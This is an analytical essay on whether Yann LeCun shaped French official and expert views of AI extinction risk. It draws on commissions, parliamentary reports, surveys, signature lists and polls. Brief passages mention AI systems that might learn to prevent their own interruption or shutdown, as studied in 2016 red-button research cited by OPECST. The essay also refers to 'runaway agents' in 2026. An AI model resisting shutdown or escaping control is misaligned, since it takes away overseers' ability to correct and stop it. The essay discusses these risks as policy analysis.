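| International rules | A world body with binding standards | Suspicious of rules that established companies want | Counts against it |

Openness is the idea LeCun is most likely to have contributed. At the hearing Aghion gave four reasons for it: outsiders can examine a model and make it more secure, users can adapt it to their own language or purpose, fewer companies need to use energy training their own, and new businesses can enter the market. LeCun makes the argument about inspection and, in a different form, the one about competition. The arguments about energy and language are more typical of French policymaking. Aghion also had his own theory of competition, which didn't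 come from computer science. He told the hearing that information technology had boosted American growth in the late 1990s, until the giants it produced discouraged newcomers and growth stagnated. He could have concluded from this, without LeCun, that AI shouldn't belong to three companies.

The members' proposal for international rules is harder to reconcile with LeCun's influence. They wanted a coalition of countries to found a World AI Organization, which would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. In October 2023, a month into the Commission's work, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive. He may have lost this argument, or he may have thought standards for finished products harmless, but either way he doesn't seem to have controlled what the report said.

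Aghion also described AI in terms LeCun tends to avoid. He told the parliamentarians that it can improve itself and automate some of the work of producing new ideas. Self-improving machines are one of the main fears in the debate about extinction, but Aghion saw them as an opportunity for growth. In 2017 he had written a paper with the economists Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that considered whether automating research could lead to explosive growth. He seems to have come to the subject through economics, and to have found it exciting rather than frightening, before LeCun could have influenced him at their Friday meetings.

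### The complaint from Pause IA

Pause IA, a French group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, later published a counter-report. The group complained that the Commission had no specialist in AI safety, that some members had conflicts of interest, and that the Commission's report confused two public appeals from 2023.

The membership list supports the complaint about expertise, at least as Pause IA means it, since none of the fifteen members had made a career of studying how advanced AI might escape human control. Nozha Boujemaa, who was in charge of digital trust at the retailer Decathlon, co-chaired a group of AI experts at the OECD, an organization of rich democracies. She could fairly object to the complaint if "safety" included ordinary reliability, but LeCun and Bengio's disagreement is not about reliability.

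The best reason to think LeCun influenced the Commission is that he was probably the member with the most developed position on extinction, and no other member had a comparable case for the opposing view. An economist or a lawyer who had never studied the question could easily have treated his answer as the scientific one. Members also heard more than 600 outside witnesses, but each stayed for only an hour or so, while the members met every Friday.

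The complaint about interests is partly right. Four of the Commission's fifteen members had ties to companies that build large AI models: LeCun to Meta, Barral to Google, and Mensch and O to Mistral, where O was an adviser and early shareholder. Some of the Commission's proposals would help such companies. Mistral, for example, could gain from a tax credit for renting computing power and from a €10 billion fund, €3 billion of it public, for AI and the companies adopting it.

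Other proposals would cost the committee members' employers money. Under a scheme called "1% AI", international companies that invest in computing power would offer 1 per cent of it to developing countries. Aghion wanted competition law to cover the whole AI supply chain, and he named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the dominant cloud computing companies. A committee that existed to serve its members' employers would be unlikely to have recommended this. The employers' interests also differed on extinction. Meta and Mistral released open models and stood to lose from public alarm, whereas Google's Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement.

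Pause IA accuses the Commission of confusing two appeals that are different but easy to mix up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Another organisation published the extinction statement two months later, and it did not call for any halt. Several people who thought a pause unworkable signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anyone who confuses the two appeals will think that the people worried about extinction want to halt research, and will miss how many of them run AI companies.

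A mistake like that would also be mild evidence that LeCun did not write the passage. He had publicly refused to sign the pause letter and was arguing with signatories of the extinction statement within days of its publication, so he was better placed than any other member to know the difference between the two. A rapporteur working from press cuttings would be more likely to confuse them.

Pause IA argues that LeCun must have had great influence on the report because he was the most eminent AI scientist in the group and the report plays down extinction. That is plausible, but the argument uses no evidence of what he did in the meetings. Julia and Mensch were also sceptics, and a majority might have formed without him.

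One vote matters little in a group like this. The members probably never voted on whether to dismiss extinction fears, but if they had, LeCun's vote would have decided the matter only if the other fourteen split seven to seven. There are 3,432 ways to choose which seven favour dismissal. If each of the fourteen were independently 70 per cent likely to favour it (an invented figure), the probability of an even split would be 3,432 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3⁷, or about 6 per cent. If each were 80 per cent likely, it would be below 1 per cent.

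LeCun could also have persuaded other members. If they would have been evenly divided without him and he persuaded five of them, he would have determined the result while casting only one of the fifteen votes. Minutes or successive drafts might reveal this by showing whether an early version took extinction more seriously, who asked for the change, and what reasons they gave.

### Ninety-five minutes in parliament

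The co-chairs' testimony to parliament in March 2024 is the nearest thing to a defence of their approach to risk, although it came before the counter-report and so was not a reply to it. Bouverot said that France had recognised the dangers of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. She called the Commission's attitude "un optimisme raisonné" (reasoned optimism). On independence from industry, she pointed to a new institute on AI and society that the École normale supérieure and Université Paris Dauphine had created without the big technology companies, and she said regulators need good public research to support them. These are sensible answers to a question about industry's influence over research, but they don't address who sat on the Commission.

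None of the eleven senators and deputies who questioned the co-chairs mentioned extinction or conflicts of interest. In an hour and thirty-five minutes, they asked about subjects including computing power, copyright, rural councils, medical deserts, fraud and the teaching of programming in nursery schools. Sylvie Vermeillet came closest to raising extinction when she asked whether artificial intelligence might develop at the expense of humankind.

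The chairman, Stéphane Piednoir, a senator and the president of OPECST, had already made extinction slightly awkward to raise. In his opening remarks, he said parliament should help the public avoid fantasies about AI, and so deal less in science fiction and more in action. His examples were mass unemployment and the replacement of humans on one side, and a miracle cure and magical growth on the other. Mensch used "science fiction" for extreme risks two years later, but the phrase is too common to trace to anyone, and Piednoir applied it mostly to economics.

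Speakers mentioned LeCun once, when Aghion cited him as one of the leading French figures in AI who, like many of their compatriots, work abroad. Aghion used him as an example of the brain drain to argue for more spending, not as an authority on risk. Speakers named Cédric Villani three times. The Toulouse team also found Villani more prominent than LeCun in newspapers from 2016 to 2019. His prominence in parliament is unsurprising, since he had been a deputy and had chaired OPECST.

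### The fight over the AI Act

While the Commission was meeting, the French government was trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The Act originally regulated uses of AI, with strict rules for risky ones such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other businesses adapt to their own needs. In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly objected, arguing that the law should regulate the applications of AI and not the technology itself. They proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, initially with no penalties.

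The best-documented way this position reached the French government was through Mistral. Cédric O, the minister responsible for digital affairs until May 2022, was advising the company by 2023. In June of that year he backed an open letter in which more than 150 executives, from companies including Renault, Siemens and Meta, warned that the draft Act would harm European competitiveness. Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate the safety of products and not the underlying models.

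LeCun agreed with them, and he saw both men on the Commission during these months, or at least had the chance to. The three probably discussed it at some point. But the French position is easy to explain without him. France had one promising maker of language models, Mistral, which was a few months old, and the government did not want to impose obligations that OpenAI could afford but Mistral could not. Germany had no figure comparable to LeCun, but it had a similar company, Aleph Alpha, and took a similar position.

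People can also oppose rules on foundation models without holding any view about extinction. Someone who thinks AI quite likely to be catastrophic might still want a French company among the leading developers. In Toulouse on 11 December, three days after negotiators reached a deal, Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. That worry about industrial decline is in keeping with the Commission's report.

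The deal kept rules for the models but made them lighter. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes are those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, have further duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. Some of the obligations don't apply to openly released models unless they are in that top group. France held out until early February 2024 before accepting the text. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 13 March, by coincidence the day Macron received the Commission's report.

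LeCun did sign a different letter that autumn, addressed to US President Joe Biden. On 30 October 2023 Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. A few days later, a group of investors, company founders and academics wrote to him that the order's broad definitions could catch small companies and open-source developers. They argued that open source makes software safer and protects against monopoly. Mensch, then LeCun's colleague on the French Commission, also signed.

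The letter shows that LeCun and Mensch were willing to campaign together on open models, where their interests and arguments overlap most. It was also an American initiative, promoted by the Californian venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Any ideas the two men were spreading at the time therefore came partly from Silicon Valley, where many investors had concluded on their own that talk of extinction was bad for business.

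### A parliamentary report without him

Parliament's own study of AI is useful because LeCun had no formal role in it. The two houses commissioned it from OPECST in July 2023, two months before Borne created the AI Commission. The report, *Les nouveaux développements de l’intelligence artificielle* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), appeared at the end of November 2024. Alexandre Sabatou belongs to the far-right Rassemblement national, Patrick Chaize to the conservative Républicains and Corinne Narassiguin to the Socialists, so they disagree on most other issues.

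OPECST's published summary states that AI feeds "angoisses irrationnelles" (irrational anxieties) as much as excessive expectations, and that its outlines are fairly well known to specialists.

French officials often place themselves between two exaggerations. Piednoir had contrasted mass unemployment with the miracle cure. Aghion told the hearing that AI should inspire neither too much pessimism nor too much optimism, and the Commission's summary warns against overestimating AI's effects in the very short term and underestimating them in the long term. This position lets them set extinction aside as one of the exaggerations without saying what is wrong with the argument for it.

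LeCun's 2016 essay, by contrast, takes one fear and gives reasons for dismissing it. If officials had been copying him, one would expect to find at least some of those reasons in their writing, but the resemblance is mainly in tone. They could still have picked up that tone indirectly, from newspapers or the Commission's report. The rapporteurs certainly knew the report, since Sabatou had questioned its co-chairs in person about venture capital, the American giants and chip production. But three politicians from rival parties, working outside LeCun's committee, ended up with much the same attitude as its members, as one would expect if that attitude was already common in French public life.

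OPECST had already published a report on AI in March 2017, by the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, whose title called for an artificial intelligence that was controlled, useful and "démystifiée". The report came a year after LeCun's Paris lectures, so his influence can't be ruled out, but demystifying technology is close to the office's official role. When OPECST met to consider the 2024 study, its first vice-president, Pierre Henriet, placed it in a line that began with the Villani report of 2018. He said that one technological revolution had taken place in those six years and that another might be coming in the next six.

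Official worries changed little after that. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of a public hearing in the 2025–26 session, the opening speaker said that advances in AI could make one dizzy. The fears he then mentioned were about jobs, the environment and copyright.

### An evaluation institute and a summit

Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models. France announced its counterpart, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted an international summit on AI. INESIA works mainly as a partnership in which the state's cybersecurity agency, Inria, the national testing laboratory and a team of government data specialists do the work. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and an arm of the economy ministry coordinate them.

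Before France set up its counterpart to the British safety institute, the AI Commission had written that the country could become a pioneer in evaluating AI if it organised its network of evaluators properly. LeCun was a member of the commission, so in a very loose sense he helped to bring about the French institute. A simpler explanation is that France had joined an international network of such institutes in 2024 and needed one of its own to take part.

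The Commission's influence is easier to see in the AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. Bouverot had told parliament in March 2024 that hosting it could be an opportunity for France to promote world governance of AI. Macron then made her his special envoy for the summit, and Martin Tisné, another member of the Commission, led the work on AI in the public interest. Britain had called its November 2023 summit the AI Safety Summit, but France replaced "Safety" with "Action" and spread the programme over public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and international governance.

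Several of the Commission's ideas reappeared at the summit. In 2024 the Commission had proposed an international fund for public-interest AI with €500 million a year, and France and its partners used the summit to launch Current AI, a foundation with much the same purpose and an initial $400 million. About sixty countries and organisations signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government complained that the text did too little on national security. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to the risks of fast-improving systems.

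France most visibly moved an international discussion away from catastrophe at the Paris AI Action Summit, which was run partly by people who had sat on a committee with LeCun every Friday for six months. He could have had a real but indirect influence by convincing Bouverot or Tisné that extinction was a distraction, and this would have left little written evidence. But the agenda they put in place of extinction was not his. Current AI and the environmental pledges came from Tisné's field and from concerns Bouverot had raised in parliament, where she regretted that the Commission hadn't dealt more fully with AI's environmental impact. Macron, who announced €109 billion of private investment that week, wanted data centres. All three had enough reason to give extinction a small place on the programme without having any opinion on whether LeCun was right.

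### The Paris Call

By the autumn of 2026, French policy had shifted. On 9 November, Macron brought together about fifty people in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of large AI laboratories. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that he warned of "real risks" to security and that participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

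The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six countries and ten companies signed. The text is also available as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories call for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" and describe the opportunities and risks of the most advanced models as inherently global. They say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of these risks alone.

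OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French AI safety centre CeSIA replied that the agreement is too weak. The criticism has merit, because the signatories accepted outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

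Macron had promised to back LeCun's company, yet he put safety at the centre of a diplomatic initiative with Anthropic among the signatories. Four weeks earlier, LeCun had told an audience in Seoul that AI ruling over humanity was science fiction. The initiative suggests that LeCun did not strongly influence the French government's thinking about AI risk.

Macron may have changed his emphasis without coming to fear extinction. After that summer's runaway agents, the threat of cyberattacks alone could lead a government to want incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms. LeCun could accept much of the Call too, since his complaint about bad sandboxes is a decent argument for having someone inspect them.

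Mistral's signature is similarly ambiguous. In February 2026 Mensch called warnings about extreme risks mostly distraction tactics, but nine months later his company signed a safety declaration alongside the competitors he had in mind. He may have become more worried, or he may have decided that signing had little downside because the text set no deadlines and had the French president's backing.

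## Surveys and signature lists

Most of the people quoted so far are company founders, members of government committees or winners of famous prizes. Most French AI experts are less prominent and have never told a journalist what they think about extinction risk. None of the large surveys of AI researchers reports French answers separately, so they can't show whether French experts as a group are sceptical. The international results do show what AI researchers in general think and how much their answers depend on the question.

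### The 5 per cent figure

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, an American group that studies existential risk. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at major AI conferences or in journals, and 2,778 of them, roughly one in seven, took part.

The survey's report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reproduces three versions of the question about extinction. Each participant saw only one. The first was about the likelihood that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The 1,321 people who answered the first version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and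 After a Public Event* (2026). Some very high answers raised the mean well above the median.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that LeCun believes the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero. Half of the AI Impacts respondents put it at 5 per cent or more, so he is more sceptical than at least half of them. If French researchers answered like the other respondents, it would be odd to call them risk sceptics as a group, since few people consider a 5 per cent chance of losing humanity's future negligible.

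Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He has a point, since a researcher who has never considered the matter and has to fill in a percentage might write 5 as a polite way of saying "probably not". But many respondents gave far higher numbers, and politeness probably doesn't explain all of them.

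Survey results depend at least as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question, and their median was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. A French survey advertised as being about extinction would probably attract too many worried people for the same reason, along with a few who wanted to object to the premise.

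### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey in which respondents had to raise extinction themselves. The team emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into about fifty categories, sometimes placing an answer in more than one.

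Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4 per cent. Some related worries went into other categories, such as alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent). Existential risk and these two categories together come to no more than 8.4 per cent.

The UCL and AI Impacts results can both be true of the same person, although they seem to conflict. Someone may think there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still worry more about fraud next year. The UCL question shows what researchers worry about, and a person whose greatest fear is misinformation may or may not think extinction is nonsense. Neither survey measures the share of risk sceptics.

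O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents where they worked. The United States supplied 25 per cent of respondents, the United Kingdom 11 per cent, China 8 per cent, and the European Union as a whole 29 per cent. France was not in the top three, so it can't have supplied much more than 8 per cent, or about 300 people. If 3.4 per cent of those 300 named existential risk, that would be ten people, and with so few the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2 to 6 per cent. Somebody could still separate out the French answers. The team did this for Britain and found no substantial differences from the rest.

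Counting people by the country they work in would also misclassify some of them for this purpose. LeCun would count as American, as would any of his Paris students who moved to California, and a Canadian at Inria would count as French. To find out whether a French education makes people sceptical, researchers would have to ask them where they studied.

Most of the UCL respondents wanted advanced models to be open source. In another survey, which the UCL team describe, 76 per cent of 475 AAAI members thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In 2024, a French researcher who favoured open models, doubted that bigger language models would reach human-level intelligence and worried more about misuse than extinction would have been fairly ordinary anywhere, even if they sounded like a follower of LeCun. This favours the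 common cause account, under which people with no connection to LeCun should share his views.

However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about the main ideas of AI safety. People who have not studied an argument are more likely to take a famous colleague's word for it, so LeCun could have influenced experts in France, just as Hinton could have in Canada.

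These surveys came before the runaway agents and the mathematical proofs of 2026, so opinions may have changed since. The most recent, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), found that 33 per cent of AI practitioners viewed the technology's long-term impact favourably, compared with 56 per cent of the experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that opinion changed. A practitioner can also be pessimistic about AI because of misinformation, which was among the main concerns in both surveys, without fearing extinction.

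The belief that French AI experts are uniformly sceptical about extinction may be true, but it rests on the remarks of a few dozen prominent people rather than on any measurement of expert opinion. The difference between French and foreign researchers that LeCun's influence is supposed to explain may be small or nonexistent.

### Six French names

Signature lists at least name people. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the extinction statement of 2023, had about 690 signatories by October 2024. Six of them gave a French institution:

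- Joseph Sifakis, the Turing Award winner, of the CNRS and the university in Grenoble
- Simon Thorpe, a CNRS research director in Toulouse
- J. Mark Cock, also a CNRS research director
- Franck Varenne, a philosopher at the University of Rouen
- Mounîm El-Yacoubi, a professor at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris
- Vincent Corruble, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University

The Center labels Thorpe, El-Yacoubi and Corruble as AI scientists. Its labels are rough, since it puts Sifakis among the "other notable figures" but counts a director of marketing science at Meta as an AI scientist. The table compares France with its three largest neighbours in the European Union, using approximate counts from the same list.

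| Country of institution | Signatories | Labelled AI scientists | Signatories per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 11 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 15 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Italy | 8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| France | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |

France comes last for its size, as one would expect if LeCun, or anything else about France, had discouraged people from signing. But it has as many AI scientists on the list as Spain and one more than Italy, and five more French signatures would have tied it with Spain in the first column.

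France has 6 of about 690 signatories, or 0.9 per cent. The relevant comparison is with its share of the world's AI researchers, which depends on who counts as one. The UCL sample suggests only that this share is no more than about 8 per cent. If it is 3 per cent, one would expect about 21 French names, and six looks like a striking refusal to sign.

However, the list is short of Europeans generally. By a rough count, 80 signatories, or 12 per cent of the total, gave an institution in the European Union, whereas 29 per cent of the UCL respondents lived there. Europeans therefore signed at about 0.4 times the expected rate. Applying the same discount to France reduces the expected 21 names to about 8. If people sign independently of one another, six or fewer would then turn up by chance roughly one time in four, and the low French count would need no explanation specific to France. But this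 depends on France's real share of researchers, which the list doesn't show. If that share is 5 per cent, the expected number after the discount is 14, and six is hard to put down to luck.

A count by institution also leaves out French people abroad. Jean-Claude Latombe, a French-born roboticist, signed as an emeritus professor at Stanford, and Arthur Douillard, who did his doctorate in Paris, signed with Google DeepMind as his affiliation.

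### Why a missing signature means little

Seven people at Duke University in North Carolina signed the statement, one more than in the whole of France. The difference presumably reflects how the statement circulated rather than greater fear of AI at Duke. Somebody there probably passed it round, and one of those who signed is a professor of history. Such lists grow through friends and colleagues, and an American organisation writing in English will reach American academics sooner than French ones.

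A researcher who fears extinction may not sign a statement about it, either because they never sign anything or because they dislike the other signatories. A French academic who distrusts the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement might agree with all of it and still not sign. Others might accept the danger but not the comparison with nuclear war.

A researcher's absence from a signature list is weak evidence about their views. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 French researchers are worried about extinction, and that 2 per cent of the worried ones sign and none of the others do. Eight people sign. Of the 992 who don't, 392 are worried, which is 39.5 per cent. Learning that a particular researcher didn't sign therefore lowers the chance that they are worried from 40 per cent to 39.5.

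LeCun's absence is different because he certainly knew about the statement and publicly argued against it. The Decoder, a German technology site, noted at the time that both he and Meta were missing. However, a research scientist at Meta AI is on the later list, so it was possible to sign while working for LeCun's employer.

Still, signatures could reveal one kind of influence better than a survey can. If LeCun made it embarrassing to express alarm without changing what people believed, French researchers would sign less often than equally worried foreign colleagues. Detecting this would require comparing the list with an anonymous survey of French and foreign researchers, but no such survey currently exists.

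### Later statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, and by the end of the month almost 65,000 people had signed it, including eight Nobel laureates. The Decoder reported that it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely, along with "strong public buy-in". The Institute's total has no breakdown by country. Even a French count would be a poor measure of expert opinion, because tens of thousands of the signatories are members of the public. The statement also asked for more than its predecessor. A researcher might think a ban unworkable even if they fear extinction, and someone who cares only about jobs might support one.

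A month earlier, the French Center for AI Safety (2025), known as CeSIA, had helped launch a call at the United Nations for international "red lines" on AI. Siméon Campos signed it, which is unsurprising because he founded and runs the safety organisation SaferAI.

The statements of 2026 are even harder to use. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, are mostly American and include trade unions and religious groups. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, from November, has a prominent French signatory in Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, but his signature doesn't show what he thinks about extinction. The statement accuses one company, Anthropic, of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about. Its supporters range from Nate Soares, who runs an institute devoted to the danger of extinction, to Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns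 for faster AI development. Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, also signed.

### The French public

Pollsters have asked the French public about AI risks more directly than anyone has asked French experts. In spring 2026 OpinionWay polled the public for CeSIA, which published the results as *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. Only 8 per cent of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. Some 75 per cent feared losing control of certain AI systems, and 78 per cent worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons.

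These figures need some caution because CeSIA campaigns on AI safety and its article gives neither the sample size nor the dates of the poll. People also readily agree that a danger is worrying when a pollster has just mentioned it. The UCL team asked researchers to name their own worries, and few named extinction. An open question might have produced a much lower figure than 75 per cent among the French public. The phrase "certain systems" is also ambiguous, since respondents could have taken it to mean delivery drones or a rogue superintelligence.

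Other polls found wariness about AI but didn't ask about catastrophe. In *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Gérard, Reich and Riedler, 2025), a Toluna Harris survey from May 2025, the French were more reserved about AI than about digital technology in general, and people who didn't use AI were especially critical. For *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), Ifop asked 1,000 adults on 16 and 17 July 2026 what images, ideas and feelings they associated with the use of AI in the next presidential campaign. Fear, rejection and loss of trust came first, at 35 per cent, but in that context people were presumably thinking of forged videos.

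Any reassuring tone LeCun set among French experts did not carry over to the public, which was already wary before his harshest remarks. In April 2023, Cluster17 (2023) polled 2,242 people and found that only 8 per cent described AI as progress for humanity. The figure was still low, at 15 per cent, among those with at least a master's-level education. LeCun might have kept public fear from rising further, but testing that would require asking the same questions in the same months in countries where he is less famous.

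The gap between experts and the public also exists outside France. The UCL team compared its survey of researchers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. It found that 9 per cent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28 per cent of the public. Britain has no national figure like LeCun telling people not to worry, and its most famous AI researcher, Hinton, has been telling them that they should.

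## French sceptics before him and French critics since

No survey shows how sceptical French experts are as a group, so the evidence has to come more from individual cases. The most useful cases are people who dismissed extinction fears independently of LeCun and people who heard his arguments and stayed worried. The reference date for both is February 2016, when LeCun set out his view in French at the Collège de France.

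### The quarrel LeCun joined

The Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA) filed its statutes on 18 July 2015, more than six months before LeCun's inaugural lecture. It wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research, which it considered the only way for humanity to avoid a dreadful future. Its president, Cédric Sauviat, met the deputy and senator preparing a report on AI for OPECST, parliament's science office. De Ganay and Gillot (2017) wrote in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* that his case was well constructed but his analysis was excessive or even unfounded. They believed that no other country had such an association.

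In January 2017 the government announced that 65 per cent of French people were worried about the development of AI, compared with 36 per cent of the British and 22 per cent of Americans. The French figure came from an Ifop poll about the growing autonomy of machines, and people in the three countries may not have been asked the same question. Even so, French scientists had an anxious public to reassure, with or without LeCun's influence.

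They also had a practical reason to do it. The rapporteurs say that alarming images of AI constrain research, because the public has to accept the work. AI had already been through two "winters", when enthusiasm and funding slumped in the 1970s and the 1990s, and anyone who remembered them might fear a third. That fear could plausibly be the shared reason that the common cause account needs, though it isn't especially French, since American and British laboratories went through the same winters.

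De Ganay and Gillot blamed much of the anxiety on an open letter of January 2015, signed by about 700 researchers and entrepreneurs. They complained that no serious argument supported its warning and that it had fed "angoisses irrationnelles" (irrational anxieties). This was a little unfair, since the letter mostly asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial. LeCun signed the letter, so the rapporteurs' contempt for it probably didn't come from him. In 2024, different OPECST rapporteurs used the same two words about fear of AI. The office had been using the phrase, which may sound like LeCun, for seven years.

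### What parliament took from him in 2017

OPECST adopted the report unanimously on 14 March 2017. It contains firmer evidence of LeCun's reach than anything in the AI Commission's work seven years later, because de Ganay and Gillot quote him by name on this subject. In a July 2016 article, he had asked why anyone should believe in a moment of rupture when machines become superior to people. He wrote that machines would simply get more intelligent and easier to use, and would amplify our own intelligence. He added that many catastrophe scenarios came from people who did not know the field's current limits.

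A few paragraphs later, the rapporteurs write that the idea of augmented intelligence has convinced them. LeCun was only one of several people who had suggested it to them. Rob High of IBM preferred to speak of tools that extend human cognitive abilities. Greg Corrado, whom they met at Google's headquarters, said that "augmented" was a better word than "artificial". Jean-Claude Heudin, a French AI researcher, described the technology as a sort of third hemisphere of the brain. High and Corrado, like LeCun, worked for companies with AI to sell.

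This also makes the test of wording less reliable for the idea of AI as an amplifier of human intelligence. It was one of the distinctive ideas in LeCun's 2016 essay, but if IBM and Google were telling French politicians much the same thing within a year, a French colleague who repeated it could have picked it up from any of the three. The comparison with a rat is still better evidence of borrowing from LeCun.

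*Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence* is more careful on the main question than its title suggests. The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, wrote that it makes no sense to deny the possibility of strong AI, meaning a machine with intelligence comparable to a person's, and that nobody can reasonably predict when it will arrive. The official English summary calls the long-run threat from superintelligence "uncertain" and its imminence "just a fantasy". LeCun could have agreed with most of that in 2017.

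He would have found their reasons harder to accept. They said catastrophists forget that human intelligence can't be reduced to calculation, and they found the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room persuasive. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. People outside think he speaks the language, but he understands nothing. Searle concluded that a computer following rules can imitate a mind without having one.

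LeCun believes that machines will eventually match and surpass human intelligence, so he can't hold that intelligence is beyond calculation. That argument also gives little reason to dismiss the risk of extinction, because a system can do harm without understanding what it does. For example, the man in Searle's Chinese room could successfully order poison in perfect Chinese without understanding the order.

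The rapporteurs also took seriously a problem that LeCun tends to dismiss. They wrote that people must always be able to stop a robot, and perhaps any AI system, and that this needed more research. They mentioned Google's 2016 work on machines that might learn to prevent their own interruption, and on a "red button" to switch them off. CERNA, the French ethics commission for digital research, had asked whether a robot could or should ever prevent a user from turning it off. Russell's coffee robot illustrates the same problem, which appeared in this French parliamentary document two years before LeCun told Russell that it belonged to a fantasy world.

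The rapporteurs also met Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did most to spread the argument for existential risk, and his colleague Stuart Armstrong, who thought that strong AI might arrive sooner than expected. They heard both sides and chose the reassuring one, with some reservations. LeCun helped them phrase that conclusion and might have strengthened it, but they had plenty of other material to base it on.

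### Ganascia and the end of history by computer

That material included the work of Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher in Paris. In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, Ganascia (2017) attacked the belief that machines will soon improve themselves so fast that people lose control of their own history. The book appeared about a year after LeCun's lectures, so its targets and arguments are better evidence than its date that Ganascia formed his views independently of LeCun.

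Ganascia's main opponent is Ray Kurzweil of Google, who predicts that machines will overtake human intelligence by 2045. Kurzweil reasons from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Ganascia replies that past regularity does not guarantee future regularity, and that a faster computer is not necessarily more intelligent. He also compares believers in the singularity to the Gnostics, ancient religious sects that hoped secret knowledge would free them from a botched world. He likens the technology companies to arsonists who join the fire brigade, because they warn of a danger they create and then offer to protect us from it.

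LeCun makes a different case, based on how engineers build machines and what objectives they give them. Ganascia argues from the philosophy of science and the history of religion, and he was criticising companies like the one that employed LeCun. He had been working between AI and the humanities for some time. Gras (2014), in *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques*, interviewed him alongside Milad Doueihi, a historian of religions, about the history of AI and what humanism could mean in a digital culture.

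The comparison with religion has persisted in France. Ben-Ari (2017), who reviewed the book that July in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution*, found Ganascia's parallel with the monotheistic faiths striking. In 2024, Arthur Mensch called the American fascination with superhuman machines "very religious". If Mensch got the idea from a Frenchman, Ganascia is a likelier source than LeCun, but American critics had been joking about a "rapture of the nerds" for decades, so he may not have got it from anyone in particular.

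Ganascia also comes from a different tradition of AI than LeCun. Much of his work is in symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit concepts and rules, while LeCun spent his career on neural networks. The two camps competed for money and prestige for years, and Ganascia has no special reason to defer to LeCun about what intelligence is.

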